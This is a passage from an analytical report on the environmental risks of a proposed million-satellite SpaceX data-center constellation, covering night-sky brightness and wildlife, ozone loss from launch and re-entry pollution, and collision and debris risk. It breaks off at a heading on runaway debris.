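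All of these levels are at least 100 times what Hainaut's satellites would add. Animals also cope with far larger natural changes, since the ground is about 200 times brighter under a full moon than on a moonless night. Near towns, streetlights would be much brighter than the satellite glow. If Hainaut is right, that glow is unlikely to have much effect on growth, breeding or feeding.

If satellites made the sky ten times brighter near twilight, there would be enough light for bream to hunt. The light would still be dimmer than a half moon, but it would brighten the evenings that are now darkest, month after month. Some animals adjust their activity to the monthly cycle of moonlight. *Nocturnal lighting in animal research should be replicable* describes a nocturnal bee that forages after twilight only when there is moonlight, and owl monkeys that are less active on new-moon nights and make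 up for it the next morning. Nobody knows whether a few hours of satellite light would change how these animals behave.

### Animals that steer by the stars

Star navigation raises a different problem because it depends on whether an animal can recognize a pattern. The petitioners mentioned birds that navigate by starlight. Cottier (2024) reports in *From Songbirds to Dung Beetles, These Animals Can Navigate by Starlight* that star navigation is far more common among animals than people might think.

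The African dung beetle, one of the best-studied cases, rolls its ball of dung away in a straight line, usually guided by polarized moonlight and, on moonless nights, by the Milky Way. The biologist Marie Dacke told National Geographic that the beetle's compound eyes cannot pick out single stars but see the Milky Way as a bright streak. Foster and colleagues built a small planetarium for the beetles with LED lights. *Dung Beetles Navigate Using the Milky Way* (2022) reports that the beetles could tell one arm of the Milky Way from the other when their brightness differed by as little as 13 percent. After the team added simulated city lights, Foster concluded that light pollution might be forcing beetles to abandon the Milky Way as a compass.

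An even glow reduces contrast in proportion to how much it brightens the sky. If satellites made the sky 10 percent brighter, a contrast of 13 percent would fall to about 12 percent, and the beetles would lose only the faintest features they can now use. If the sky became ten times brighter, the same contrast would fall to 1.3 percent, and the Milky Way might disappear for them. Many of the satellites, however, would form a ring along the line between day and night, and an insect that cannot see single points of light might perceive a dense ring as a second streak. Measuring average sky brightness would not reveal this possible effect.

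Bogong moths in Australia can migrate more than 1,000 km to cool mountain caves, and they appear to follow the pattern of stars across the sky, according to Astronomy's *Animal astronomers*. Popular Science's *Migrating moths can read the stars* reports that this is the first known case of an invertebrate using the sky to direct a long-distance migration. The moths also sense the Earth's magnetic field, so a confusing sky would not necessarily leave them lost. Harbor seals can see individual stars and may use them to search for food, but researchers have not confirmed this in the wild.

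To these animals, a satellite could look like a star that crosses the sky in minutes. They might ignore it because it moves, or it might make the real star pattern harder to read. No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of satellites, or similar moving lights, on any animal that navigates by the stars. Researchers could do this fairly cheaply in a planetarium like Foster's, so an environmental review could have produced new evidence instead of just summarizing old studies.

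### Star navigation by people

The petitioners' main cultural example is wayfinding, the Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander practice of crossing the ocean without instruments. Navigators memorize a "star compass," a map of the horizon based on where particular stars rise and set. The petitioners wrote that satellites could obscure these stars. They cited a 1987 book on navigation and a magazine article about light pollution, neither of which tested the effect of satellites.

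Making the night sky a few percent brighter would not hide a bright star, but the number of visible satellites is a more plausible problem for navigators. Satellites would be most crowded, though also faintest, near the horizon, where navigators look for rising and setting stars. An experienced navigator could usually recognize a satellite by its movement, but might find it harder to identify a star through a gap in the clouds.

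The petitioners also described the night sky as a sacred cultural landscape. For people who value the sky because it is the one their ancestors knew, thousands of new moving lights would alter it even if every star used for navigation stayed visible. Scientists can predict how many lights people would see, but not how much that loss would matter. An environmental review would at least have required asking the people affected.

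### The loss of an unaltered sky

DarkSky similarly told the FCC that its members go to the wilderness for solitude and to escape technology, and that passing satellites would spoil the experience. Campers can get away from streetlights by traveling farther from a city, but they would see more satellites there because a darker sky reveals fainter objects.

The petitioners overstated the change by comparing "more than one million moving points of light" with about 5,000 visible stars. Most of the satellites would be below the horizon, in shadow or too faint to see from any one place. Mallama, Karpov and Cole made a fairer comparison by scaling up their 2025 counts a hundredfold. Averaged over the night, roughly 800 satellites and 2,700 stars would then be visible above the horizon, a ratio of about 29 percent, with more satellites near twilight. The estimate assumes the new satellites would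 resemble today's in brightness and altitude.

They also argued that people would notice the satellites more than the stars, because movement attracts attention and, at night, the eye is most sensitive away from the center of vision. Under a dark sky, there is already a 59 percent chance that at least one artificial object is visible in that part of a person's view. With a million satellites, about 90 would be visible there. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it on observers.

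### Dark-sky tourism

The petitioners wrote that dark-sky tourism on the Colorado Plateau, a region of canyons and national parks in the American Southwest, would generate $5.8 billion in visitor spending and support more than 10,000 jobs a year through the 2020s. The figures come from a projection that the economists David Mitchell and Terrel Gallaway published in *Tourism Review* in 2019. The $5.8 billion is almost certainly a total for the decade, because that implies about $58,000 in visitor spending per job per year, which is more realistic than the $580,000 implied by an annual figure.

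This estimate covers the value of the whole activity, not the portion satellites would destroy. For the possible loss, the petitioners relied on a 2024 survey by Guanyi Yang and colleagues for Colorado College's State of the Rockies Project, writing that almost half of visitors might visit less if the quality of the night sky declined. But the survey covered only one park, Great Sand Dunes in Colorado, and people who say they might stay away do not always do so.

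"Quality" could also mean several things. A visitor may picture a sky so washed out by city lights that the Milky Way has disappeared. If Hainaut's estimate is right, the Milky Way would still be visible above the parks, with hundreds of satellites moving across it. Some visitors would probably dislike that enough to stay away, but neither source estimates how many. That number matters to the towns near the 34 National Park Service sites that DarkSky has certified as dark-sky parks. A survey that showed visitors realistic simulations of the satellites would give a better estimate than the figures the petitioners gave the FCC.

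## Pollution of the upper atmosphere by launches and re-entries

Satellite constellations pollute the atmosphere when rockets burn propellant during launch and when old satellites burn up on re-entry. In the July petition, DarkSky International, Environment America, and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility warned of "potentially catastrophic" pollution that could damage the climate, the ozone layer and human health. Nobody has measured harm near that scale from today's launches and re-entries. But today's traffic is tiny compared with what a million satellites would need, and scientists have only begun to work out how the effects would grow.

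The height at which a pollutant enters the air matters as much as the amount. Soot from a chimney or a truck stays in the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where rain washes most of it out within days or weeks. The stratosphere, roughly 15 to 50 km up, lies above the weather. Particles there have to sink under their own weight or drift toward the poles on slow currents before rain can remove them. *Impact of Rocket Launch and Space Debris Air Pollutant Emissions* (Ryan, Marais and colleagues, 2022) cites lifetimes of 1.4 years for soot particles 0.08 micrometers in radius and 3.8 years for those 0.03 micrometers in radius.

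They calculated that after a decade of moderate growth, rockets would supply about 0.01 percent of the world's soot but cause about 3 percent of soot's warming effect. Ton for ton, rocket soot was about 375 times as potent as soot from other sources. *Radiative Forcing and Ozone Depletion of a Decade of Satellite Megaconstellation Missions* (Barker, Marais and colleagues, 2026) later raised the figure to 540 times the effect of soot released near the ground, according to *The Upper Atmosphere is Seeing an Increased Amount of Pollution* (2026).

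### What different rockets emit

The stratosphere also contains the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet light. Chlorine destroys ozone as a catalyst. A chlorine atom reacts with an ozone molecule to form chlorine monoxide and ordinary oxygen. The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine atom to destroy more ozone. Nitrogen oxides destroy ozone through a similar cycle.

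Soot acts mainly by absorbing sunlight. This warms the surrounding air, which speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone and changes the winds that distribute it. Water vapor can add to ozone loss by forming reactive hydrogen compounds and by feeding the thin polar clouds on which chlorine becomes reactive. Chlorine also becomes reactive on particles of aluminum oxide (alumina), where two fairly harmless chlorine compounds react to produce chlorine gas, which sunlight splits into atoms that attack ozone.

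How much of each pollutant a rocket emits depends on its propellant. Ryan and colleagues used these figures, in grams per kilogram burned:

| Propellant | Nitrogen oxides | Water vapor | Soot | Chlorine compounds | Aluminum oxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerosene | 14 | 300 | 35 | none | none |
| Hydrazine-based fuels | 20 | 550 | 4 | none | none |
| Liquid hydrogen | 33 | 1,000 | none | none | none |
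| Solid fuel | 3 | 370 | 4 | 213 | 380 |

SpaceX's Falcon 9, which launches its Starlink satellites, burns kerosene, the sootiest of these propellants. Of these, only solid fuel emits chlorine, and rockets use it mostly in strap-on boosters.

Starship, the rocket that SpaceX needs for its data centers, burns methane, which is missing from the table. Methane and oxygen contain no chlorine or aluminum, so Starship avoids the worst pollutants of solid boosters. Engineers generally expect methane to make less soot than kerosene, but they don't know how much less. *The Role of Propellant Type, Re-Entry, and Plume Reactions* (Vliex, van 't Hoff and Dedoussi, 2026) modeled the world's launches in 2022 but left out the year's only methane rocket, because the researchers could find no measurement or estimate of its emissions. Omitting one launch made little difference to their result, but without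 emissions data no one can reliably calculate what thousands of Starship launches would do.

### Models of ozone loss and warming

Four recent studies estimated the effect of the whole space industry on ozone.

| Study | Launches a year | Re-entries included | Loss of global ozone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | 103, growing to about 170 over a decade | Yes | 0.01% |
| Revell and colleagues, lower case | 884 | No | 0.17% |
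| Revell and colleagues, higher case | 2,040 | No | 0.29% |
| Vliex and colleagues | 186 | Yes | 0.03% |
| Barker and colleagues | 2020–2022 trend, continued to 2029 | Yes | 0.02% |

Ryan and colleagues started with the launches of 2019 and increased them by 5.6 percent a year. Nitrogen oxides, mostly from re-entries, and chlorine from solid fuel each caused about half of the ozone loss. The loss peaked at 0.15 percent, in the upper stratosphere over the Arctic in spring. The growth rate now looks far too low, because the world made 329 launches in 2025, according to Physics World's *Soot from rocket launches is polluting Earth's upper atmosphere* (2026), almost twice as many as the scenario reached after ten years.

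*Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* (Revell, Bannister and colleagues, 2025) tested much faster growth. It assumed that each of 17 launch sites would send up a rocket every three days in the higher case, or every week in the lower one, with the same mix of rockets as in 2019. The estimated ozone loss in the higher case is 0.29 percent, with a statistical range of 0.04 to 0.54 percent. In the lower case, the range includes zero. The ozone layer is still about 2 percent thinner than it was before industrial chemicals damaged it, and it has been recovering by about 0.3 percent a decade, so launches in the higher case would cancel roughly ten years of recovery.

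Most of that loss came from the chlorine in solid fuel, with soot second. Revell and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the growth in use of solid-fuel boosters. Starmind's launches would not emit this chlorine, so the result is a poor guide to Starship's effects.

Vliex and colleagues, by contrast, attributed 88 percent of the ozone loss to nitrogen oxides from re-entry. These form because a falling object, whatever it is made of, heats the air around it so strongly that nitrogen and oxygen combine. Nobody has the data to calculate the amount for each re-entry, so the study's most important result depends on the same rule of thumb that Ryan and colleagues used. It assumes that an object that burns up produces its own weight in nitrogen oxides. For reusable stages that survive, the study used 17.5 percent of their weight, a figure from estimates for the Space Shuttle.

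The studies disagree partly because their models represent different effects. Revell and colleagues left out re-entries. Vliex and colleagues, like Ryan and colleagues, used a model in which past weather records set the temperature and winds, so soot could not warm the air and speed up ozone loss. A model that included both re-entries and warming by soot might well find a larger total loss than a model with only one of them.

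Barker and colleagues studied large constellations and projected that all launches together would reduce ozone by 0.02 percent by 2029, according to TUN's *Satellite Megaconstellations Are Polluting the Upper Atmosphere*. Gizmodo's *The Satellite Industry Boom Is Driving an Untested Geoengineering Experiment, Scientists Warn* reports that the constellations' share of the industry's effect on climate would rise from 35 percent in 2020 to 42 percent in 2029. Marais told Gizmodo that the projection had already proved conservative, because launches and propellant use grew faster in 2023 and 2024 than the team had assumed.

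Estimates of the effect on climate are also small so far. Scientists measure it as radiative forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance in watts per square meter. Ryan and colleagues found 3.9 milliwatts per square meter after a decade of growth, and Vliex and colleagues found 4.1 for 2022 alone, compared with more than 2,000 from the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air. Rocket soot absorbs sunlight high up, which warms the stratosphere but reduces the light reaching the surface, so a positive figure does not mean that the ground warms by a matching amount.

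The petitioners used a much higher estimate, writing that 1,000 launches a year of rockets burning hydrocarbons would, after a decade, upset the energy balance about as much as ordinary aviation does. That estimate comes from a 2010 study by Martin Ross and colleagues of small tourist rockets that burn a rubber-like fuel. Ryan and colleagues compared the study with their own tourism scenario. Ross and colleagues had found more than five times the forcing from less than half as much soot, partly because they assumed that the soot would build up much more. The petitioners' figure is therefore at the high end of the published range for small rockets, but Starship is so much larger that the figure may understate the effect of its launches.

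### The launches that a million satellites would need

Maintaining the full constellation would require 4,000 to 6,700 Starship launches a year. That would be 12 to 20 times the world total for 2025, and two to three times the higher case that Revell and colleagues modeled.

Counting launches understates the difference, because Starship is so large. It is assumed here to burn about 5,000 tons of methane and oxygen per flight. By Vliex and colleagues' count, all the rockets launched in 2022 burned about 62,000 tons in total, an average of about 330 tons each. The table shows the results for the roughly 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have already cleared and for the full constellation. Nobody has published a figure for Starship's soot, so the table uses two guesses for how much soot methane makes per kilogram: 1 percent and 10 percent as much as kerosene.

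| | Launches now permitted | Full fleet, 50 per launch | Full fleet, 30 per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches a year | 145 | 4,000 | 6,700 |
| Propellant, tons | 725,000 | 20 million | 33 million |
| Compared with all rockets in 2022 | 12 times | 320 times | 540 times |
| Soot at 1% of the kerosene rate, tons | 250 | 7,000 | 12,000 |
| Soot at 10% of the kerosene rate, tons | 2,500 | 70,000 | 117,000 |

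For comparison, Ryan and colleagues calculated that all rocket launches in 2019 emitted about 500 tons of soot, and Revell and colleagues assumed 4,250 tons in their higher-emissions scenario. Even if methane burned a hundred times more cleanly than kerosene, launches for the full constellation would emit more than either amount. Some of the soot would be released below the stratosphere, but in Ryan and colleagues' inventory nearly four-fifths was released above 15 km. An earlier simulation, also led by Maloney and cited by Revell and colleagues, found that 10,000 tons of rocket soot a year could reduce ozone in the Northern Hemisphere by up to 16 Dobson units (the standard measure of the ozone overhead), or around 5 percent.

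Water vapor could matter too. Complete combustion of methane turns about 45 percent of the propellant's mass into water, so launches for the full constellation would emit 9 to 15 million tons of water vapor a year. Revell and colleagues detected no clear effect from 105,000 tons, but that is only about one-hundredth of what these launches would emit.

The effect of the launches depends strongly on how much soot methane fuel produces, which no one has measured. The launches would be a modest problem if methane makes a thousandth as much soot as kerosene, but they could be a serious one if it makes a tenth as much. SpaceX could find out before building a constellation, because instruments on aircraft or balloons could sample the exhaust of a Starship launch now.

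SpaceX argues that present launches do little harm and that Starship is cleaner per ton of cargo because the company will reuse the whole rocket. In its March reply to objectors, it cited a GAO report that put the present effect of launches on total ozone at "much less than 0.1%." The studies above support that figure for present launches, but it does not apply to an industry burning hundreds of times as much propellant.

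Reusing rocket stages would prevent much of the pollution they cause on re-entry, but not the pollution from satellites, which operators intend to burn up. Discarded stages made up 86 percent of the mass that re-entered in 2022, according to Vliex and colleagues, and a stage that lands intact adds almost no metal to the atmosphere. It still heats the air, which produces nitrogen oxides. Modelers assume these amount to 17.5 percent of the stage's mass, so a returning upper stage of 150 tons would produce 26 tons. The 30 to 50 satellites it had carried would later produce 60 to 100 tons if each weighed two tons.

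### How a satellite turns into dust

A satellite leaves orbit at more than 7 km per second. It compresses and heats the air ahead of it until its surface melts and vaporizes, a process called ablation. *Metals from spacecraft reentry in stratospheric aerosol particles* (Murphy, Abou-Ghanem and colleagues, 2023) places most ablation between 40 and 70 km up, along a track about 300 km long. Ablation can begin higher, as in a simulation of one Falcon 9 stage's shallow re-entry in *Lithium Observations in the Mesosphere* (Gerding, Wing and colleagues, 2026), where metal began to vaporize at around 100 km.

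The metal vapor reacts with oxygen as it cools, and the oxides condense into particles far too small to see. These mix with similar dust from meteors. The particles collide and stick together as they descend, mostly near the poles, where air from higher layers sinks into the stratosphere each winter. They end up inside the droplets of sulfuric acid that make up most of the stratosphere's natural haze. Eventually the droplets reach lower air, and rain carries them to the ground.

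Murphy and colleagues tested this account by collecting the droplets. In February and March 2023, a NASA research aircraft flew from Fairbanks, Alaska, at altitudes up to 19 km. An onboard instrument vaporized more than 500,000 particles one at a time with a laser and identified the elements in each.

About 10 percent (plus or minus 7 percentage points) of the larger sulfuric acid particles in the stratosphere contained aluminum and other metals from spacecraft. The evidence that the metals came from spacecraft is strong. The particles held extra aluminum but no extra sodium, which is common in meteors and rare in spacecraft. More than 200 of them contained niobium and hafnium in the same proportion as an alloy used in rocket nozzles. The ratio of copper to aluminum also matched that of re-entering hardware.

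Spacecraft are already the main source of aluminum in these particles. Murphy and colleagues cite estimates that about 210 tons of aluminum vaporize from spacecraft each year, compared with 20 tons from meteors, which also bring in about 110 tons that do not vaporize. With tens of thousands more satellites, the share of particles containing spacecraft metals could rise to about 50 percent, the same as the share that now contains metals from meteors.

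Murphy and colleagues did not find that the metals were doing harm, but suggested that they might do so by helping ice form in polar clouds, changing the number and size of the haze droplets, or taking part in unfamiliar chemical reactions. They thought the metals were unlikely to harm health directly at ground level, because ordinary pollution delivers much larger amounts of most of them. The health risk that the petitioners raise would come mainly from extra ultraviolet light if the ozone layer thinned.

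*Measurement of a lithium plume from the uncontrolled re-entry* (Wing, Gerding and Plane, 2026) reports an earlier stage of the process than the aircraft detected. The team's instrument in Kühlungsborn, Germany, shines a laser into the sky at a wavelength that makes lithium atoms glow. They were not looking for rocket debris, according to Universe Today's *Scientists Publish the First Direct Measurement of Space Debris Pollution*. Just after midnight on February 20, 2025, the amount of lithium 96 km up rose to ten times its usual level. About 20 hours earlier, the upper stage of a Falcon 9 had re-entered the atmosphere out of control. Wing and colleagues used a weather model and radar measurements of the wind to trace the air back to the stage's path west of Ireland.

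This is the first time anyone has tied pollution at that height to a particular re-entry. It shows that the vapor can spread widely within a day and that instruments on the ground can track it. But lithium is a marker rather than the main concern, and a plume from a single rocket stage gives no estimate of the effect on ozone. Nature Asia (2026) also notes that chemical changes during descent hide some of the material from this method. Gerding and colleagues have since built an instrument that can also look for copper, hafnium and aluminum oxide.

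### Simulating the effect of aluminum oxide

Aluminum matters because satellites contain so much of it. In a study that NOAA's *Within 15 years, plummeting satellites could release enough aluminum to alter winds* (2025) describes, Chris Maloney and colleagues simulated the release of 10,000 tons of aluminum oxide a year. They considered that a plausible amount for 2040, when low Earth orbit might hold more than 60,000 satellites with lives of about five years. (NOAA's article equates this to one re-entry every one or two days, but 60,000 satellites replaced every five years works out at about 33 a day.)

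Between 20,000 and 40,000 tons of particles built up in the stratosphere, depending on their size and where the satellites came down. The particles changed how the air absorbed and gave off heat, and temperatures shifted by about 1.5 °C in parts of the upper atmosphere at high southern latitudes. The southern polar vortex, the ring of strong winds that circles Antarctica in winter, slowed by about 10 percent.

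A weaker vortex lets in warmer air, which made the springtime ozone hole smaller in the simulation. This is the opposite of what the petitioners fear, but it isn't reassuring because the simulation left out reactions on the particles' surfaces. Maloney called the study a "baby step" and hoped to repeat it with that chemistry included.

The best evidence on the chemistry comes from studies of other sources of aluminum oxide. Revell and colleagues simulated 18,000 tons a year from solid rocket motors alone and found little effect on ozone, even with an assumption that favored a large effect. They also cite a study of geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, in which 5 million tons a year reduced ozone by 10 percent. Re-entering satellites may produce particles of a different size and at a different height, so these results are only a rough guide to the scale of their effect.

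### How much metal a million satellites would add

None of these studies modeled a constellation as large as Starmind. A simple multiplication shows how far it would go beyond them:

aluminum oxide per year = satellites per year × mass of each × share that is aluminum × share of the aluminum that becomes fine particles × 1.89

The last number accounts for the oxygen that the aluminum picks up. Every other number is uncertain, so the table gives low and high cases. SpaceX's figures imply a mass of two tons for the first AI1. The larger version, with 250 kilowatts of panels, would have a mass of 3.5 tons if its ratio of power to weight is the same. SpaceX has not published the aluminum share, so 20 to 40 percent is an assumption. Murphy and colleagues write that up to 90 percent of a satellite vaporizes, but some of the metal may instead melt into droplets that fall quickly or survive as fragments,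 so the low case uses 30 percent. All the cases assume that satellites last five years and that every one re-enters.

| | Present launch permits, low | Present launch permits, high | Full fleet, low | Full fleet, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites re-entering a year | 4,350 | 7,250 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Mass of each, tons | 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Aluminum share | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of aluminum that becomes fine particles | 30% | 90% | 30% | 90% |
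| Aluminum in particles, tons | 520 | 9,100 | 24,000 | 252,000 |
| Aluminum oxide, tons | 990 | 17,000 | 45,000 | 476,000 |
| Compared with Maloney's 10,000 tons | 0.1 times | 1.7 times | 4.5 times | 48 times |
| Compared with aluminum vaporized from meteors | 26 times | 460 times | 1,200 times | 12,600 times |

The comparison with meteors is dramatic partly because meteors contain little aluminum. In total, about 10,000 tons of meteoric material reach the Earth each year, according to an estimate cited by Revell and colleagues, though the true figure could be anywhere from under 5,000 to about 15,000 tons. The full fleet would bring down 400,000 to 700,000 tons, or 40 to 70 times as much as the 10,000-ton estimate.

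If ozone loss rose in proportion to the amount of aluminum oxide, the geoengineering study would imply a loss of about 0.1 percent in the low case for the full fleet and about 1 percent in the high case. Nitrogen oxides could destroy more ozone. Vliex and colleagues attributed an ozone loss of about 0.025 percent to the 4,900 tons of hardware that re-entered in 2022. If the satellites weighed two tons each, about 80 times that mass would re-enter each year. A proportional increase in ozone loss would bring it to about 2 percent, which is as much as the ozone layer still has to recover. With 3.5-ton satellites, the loss would be about 3.6 percent.

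These estimates are extrapolations from much smaller cases, not forecasts, and the figure for nitrogen oxides also relies on the rule of thumb that a burning satellite produces its own weight in them. Either could be wrong by a large factor. But the estimates are large enough to justify running a proper model before anyone builds a fleet of that size. For the fleet that present launch permits would allow, the same method gives a loss of between 0.04 and 0.13 percent from nitrogen oxides, which would be hard to detect.

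The FCC has so far treated the question as settled. The two European Space Agency studies behind its 2022 Starlink decision found the effect of burning spacecraft negligible compared with other human activities, but Tech Newsday pointed out that they also noted large uncertainties about long-term effects. Early in 2026 the FCC approved another 7,500 Starlinks and reaffirmed its view, saying objectors had put no new information on the record in three years. The July petition added new information, citing Murphy, Maloney and Wing, among others. Specialists still consider the question open. In August 2026 the Secure World Foundation (2026) described re-entry pollution as an emerging research question in a paper submitted to the National Academies' survey of priorities for Earth science from space.

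### The claim about the magnetic field

The petitioners also wrote that metal from re-entering satellites could affect the Earth's magnetic field and disorient birds that navigate by it. They called the possibility "speculative," and it is by far the weakest of their claims about the atmosphere. Their source for the magnetic effect is a book chapter on how satellite dust might disturb the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. Their source on birds concerns electromagnetic noise from human equipment, not satellite dust.

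Earth's main magnetic field comes from molten iron moving in the core, which dust in the air cannot change. Aluminum oxide is also nonmagnetic and an electrical insulator, so any effect on the field would have to come from unoxidized metal or the surrounding charged gas. No measurement or atmospheric model described here supports such an effect. An agency could reasonably cover this in a paragraph and focus on soot, nitrogen oxides and aluminum.

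### Whether a phased rollout would reveal the harm

In March, SpaceX accepted that objectors had asked a reasonable question, given the gaps in what scientists know about satellites burning up in the atmosphere. To answer it, the company proposed starting with far fewer satellites and re-entries than the license allowed, so that it could "monitor actual effects, validate models with real-world data" and make adjustments before expanding. It also offered to schedule some re-entries during scientists' measurement campaigns.

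That offer is valuable because a scheduled re-entry would let several teams aim their instruments in advance, whereas Wing and colleagues depended on a rocket failure and a favorable wind. The teams could measure how much of the aluminum becomes fine particles, how large the particles are and how much nitrogen oxide forms. These are the main uncertainties in the estimates above, and observing a few dozen satellites would be enough to reduce them.

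Early harm to the ozone layer would be hard to detect. In the lower-launch scenario modeled by Revell and colleagues, 884 launches a year for 25 simulated years produced an ozone loss that they could not distinguish from zero, even though they held greenhouse gases and other outside influences constant. The real atmosphere varies more. Smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019 and 2020 reduced ozone over the southern middle latitudes by 3 to 5 percent for several months. Changes like that would hide the effect of the first few thousand data-center satellites, even if a million would do serious damage. A first phase without visible harm would therefore be weak evidence that the next one was safe.

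The harm might also arrive late. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes a study by Ferreira and colleagues that found re-entry particles may take up to 30 years to sink to the ozone layer. AGU's *Satellite “megaconstellations” may jeopardize recovery of ozone hole* reports that the team considered its work the first realistic estimate of this long-lived pollution. If the study is right, SpaceX could complete the constellation and replace it several times before the first phase had its full effect.

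Other evidence suggests a much shorter delay. In a simulation by Murphy and colleagues, material from re-entries began to collect in the lower stratosphere within months, and the team found spacecraft metals there in 2023 using aircraft. The delay may be shorter because sinking polar air can carry particles down much faster than gravity alone. Thirty years is better understood as an upper limit than as the expected delay.

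The length of the delay also determines whether SpaceX could undo the damage. If particles leave the stratosphere within several years, as Maloney's team expects, the air would recover fairly quickly once re-entries stopped, whereas the chlorine compounds that caused the original ozone hole last for decades. This faster recovery is the best argument for learning by doing, but operators cannot stop re-entries on demand.

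A full constellation of two-ton satellites would weigh 2 million tons. If SpaceX then discovered a problem and stopped launching, it would still have to bring that mass down over about the next five years or move it to higher orbits, where it would add to the risk of collisions. A phased rollout limits this commitment only if someone decides in advance what measurement would stop the next phase. SpaceX named no such limit in its March reply. DarkSky similarly complained that Starcloud had offered phases and further study, "but only after the Commission approves their mega-constellation."

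## Collisions, debris and fragments that reach the ground

Satellites in low Earth orbit travel at about 7.5 km per second, and a collision at that speed can break both objects into thousands of fragments. The July petitioners wanted the FCC to study this risk and the chance that pieces of a re-entering satellite will injure someone on the ground.

### How collision risk grows with numbers

Objects that cannot steer move through a band of altitude somewhat like gas molecules in a box. N objects form about N²/2 pairs, and each pair has the same small chance of colliding, so

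collisions per second = N²σv / 2V

where σ is the area within which two objects hit each other, v is their relative speed and V is the volume of the band. Doubling the number of objects therefore produces about four times as many collisions.

*Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (Lewis, 2026) uses a cross-section of 37 square meters for a current Starlink satellite and an impact speed of 7.5 km per second. Two such satellites touch if their centers pass within two radii of each other, so their collision cross-section, σ, is about 148 square meters. In a band 50 km deep at an altitude of 700 km, 10,000 of them moving at random would collide about once a week. In the same band, 250,000 satellites, roughly the number in each of the four groups of orbits that SpaceX described in March, would collide about 95 times a day. SpaceX's data centers would be much larger than Starlinks, so they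 would collide even more often.

A constellation of that size can exist only if its satellites avoid one another. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of this dependence, the CRASH Clock. It estimates how long it would take for a catastrophic collision to become likely if all satellites stopped maneuvering or operators lost track of what was in orbit. The estimate for 2018, before the large constellations, was 164 days, and it has since become far shorter.

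SpaceX told the FCC in March that its million satellites would occupy only 0.005 percent of the space between 500 and 2,000 km. It calculated this by adding up the volumes of tubes 1 km wide around each planned orbit. The arithmetic is right, but it covers only the planned orbits of working satellites. A dead satellite drifts out of its tube and slowly sinks through the orbits below, and the fragments from a collision scatter across many altitudes.

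### What steering prevents

A working satellite can move aside when trackers predict a close approach. SpaceX (2026) told the FCC in a July status report that its Starlink satellites maneuver when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. The usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000. The table shows SpaceX's reported figures and what the same rates per satellite would mean for a fleet of a million.

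| | Starlink, December 2025 to May 2026 | A million satellites, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | about 9,800 | 1,000,000 |
| Avoidance maneuvers | 207,152 | 42 million |
| Encounters in which a maneuver did not reduce the risk as intended | 22 | 4,500 |
| Satellites that could no longer steer | 4 (including June) | 700 |

The second column probably understates the maneuvers, because each satellite would have more neighbors to avoid.

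None of the 22 failed avoidances caused a collision. In 19 of them, SpaceX had poor or late information about where the other object was going, and in the other three an outage at the website that distributes tracking data delayed a warning. Better engineering by SpaceX could not have prevented most of these cases. The FCC's July 2026 licensing rules require satellite operators to share tracking data (Breaking Defense, 2026), but SpaceX complains that Chinese and Russian operators often share none.

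The status report also names the ten objects that Starlinks dodged most often. Three of them, including the top one, with 1,809 maneuvers, belong to "GUOX / ZJ Lab." These are apparently ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab, the partners behind China's planned 2,800-satellite computing constellation. Starlinks have therefore already made thousands of extra maneuvers to avoid a few small orbital computers.

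### Ten thousand satellites that cannot steer

If 1 percent of a million satellites fail, 10,000 can no longer steer. Working satellites can dodge them, but the dead ones can still hit each other. If half of the dead satellites were near 700 km and half near 975 km, where SpaceX's March plan put its main groups, the formula above would give about 28 collisions a year between them. This assumes they are Starlink-sized and move at random.

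Starlink's record suggests that 1 percent is too high. Lewis cites a count in which 1.3 percent of Starlinks launched had failed, but few of those had lost the ability to steer or leave orbit. In March, SpaceX said it had only one inactive satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation. Its July report listed four satellites that had lost control since late March, one of which had already re-entered. SpaceX also marked at least two other retired satellites as out of contact but did not list them as disposal failures.

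At a rate of four losses in seven months, about 0.35 percent of satellites would fail over five years, or 3,500 out of a million. Collisions between dead satellites increase with the square of their number, so this failure rate would reduce them from 28 a year to between three and four. Reliability therefore matters a great deal, but the estimate is based on only four failures, and a new, much larger satellite might be less reliable than Starlink's.

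How long a failed satellite stays in orbit depends on its altitude. At 500 km, there is still enough air to slow a satellite and bring it down within a few years. One of the dead Starlinks was at 462 km in June, and SpaceX expected it to fall in 0.81 years. Higher up, the air is so thin that debris can stay in orbit for centuries.

Two breakups show how debris stays in orbit longer at greater heights. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites in a missile test at 800 to 1,000 km, and in 2009 a dead Russian satellite hit a working American one at about 790 km. According to *Averting 'Gravity'* (Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026), about 2,100 of the more than 3,500 fragments from the missile test, or some 60 percent, were still in orbit in 2026, compared with about 30 percent of those from the lower collision.

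In a constellation that is continually replaced, the number of dead satellites in orbit levels off at the number that fail each year multiplied by the years each one stays up. With a 1 percent failure rate and 200,000 replacements a year, 2,000 satellites would fail annually. If each fell after 0.81 years, about 1,600 dead satellites would be in orbit at any time. If each stayed up for a century, the total would eventually reach 200,000.

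Nobody could remove 10,000 satellites from orbit. Gopalan and Honnappa note that no company or agency had removed any debris from orbit by 2026, and that planned missions to collect one or a few large objects cost around $100 million each. At that price per satellite, removing all 10,000 would cost $1 trillion.

### Rules for old satellites

An operator may comply with the FCC's five-year disposal limit by lowering a satellite's orbit, shutting the satellite down and letting atmospheric drag bring it out of orbit. Shutdown includes draining the fuel tanks and batteries so that they cannot explode, but the satellite then cannot steer for the rest of its descent.

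This rule works tolerably for a few satellites. But an operator retiring 200,000 a year could obey it and still have up to a million shut-down satellites drifting through lower orbits at once, as many as in the working fleet. The two-year limit that the petitioners proposed would reduce the maximum to 400,000. Lewis instead recommends that operators keep control of each satellite until it re-enters, as SpaceX does with Starlink. This was consistently safer in his calculations.

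SpaceX's other disposal options also have risks. A satellite raised above 2,000 km stays there almost indefinitely, and one that fails on its way to an orbit around the Sun could be stranded in a long-lived orbit around Earth.

### Runaway debris

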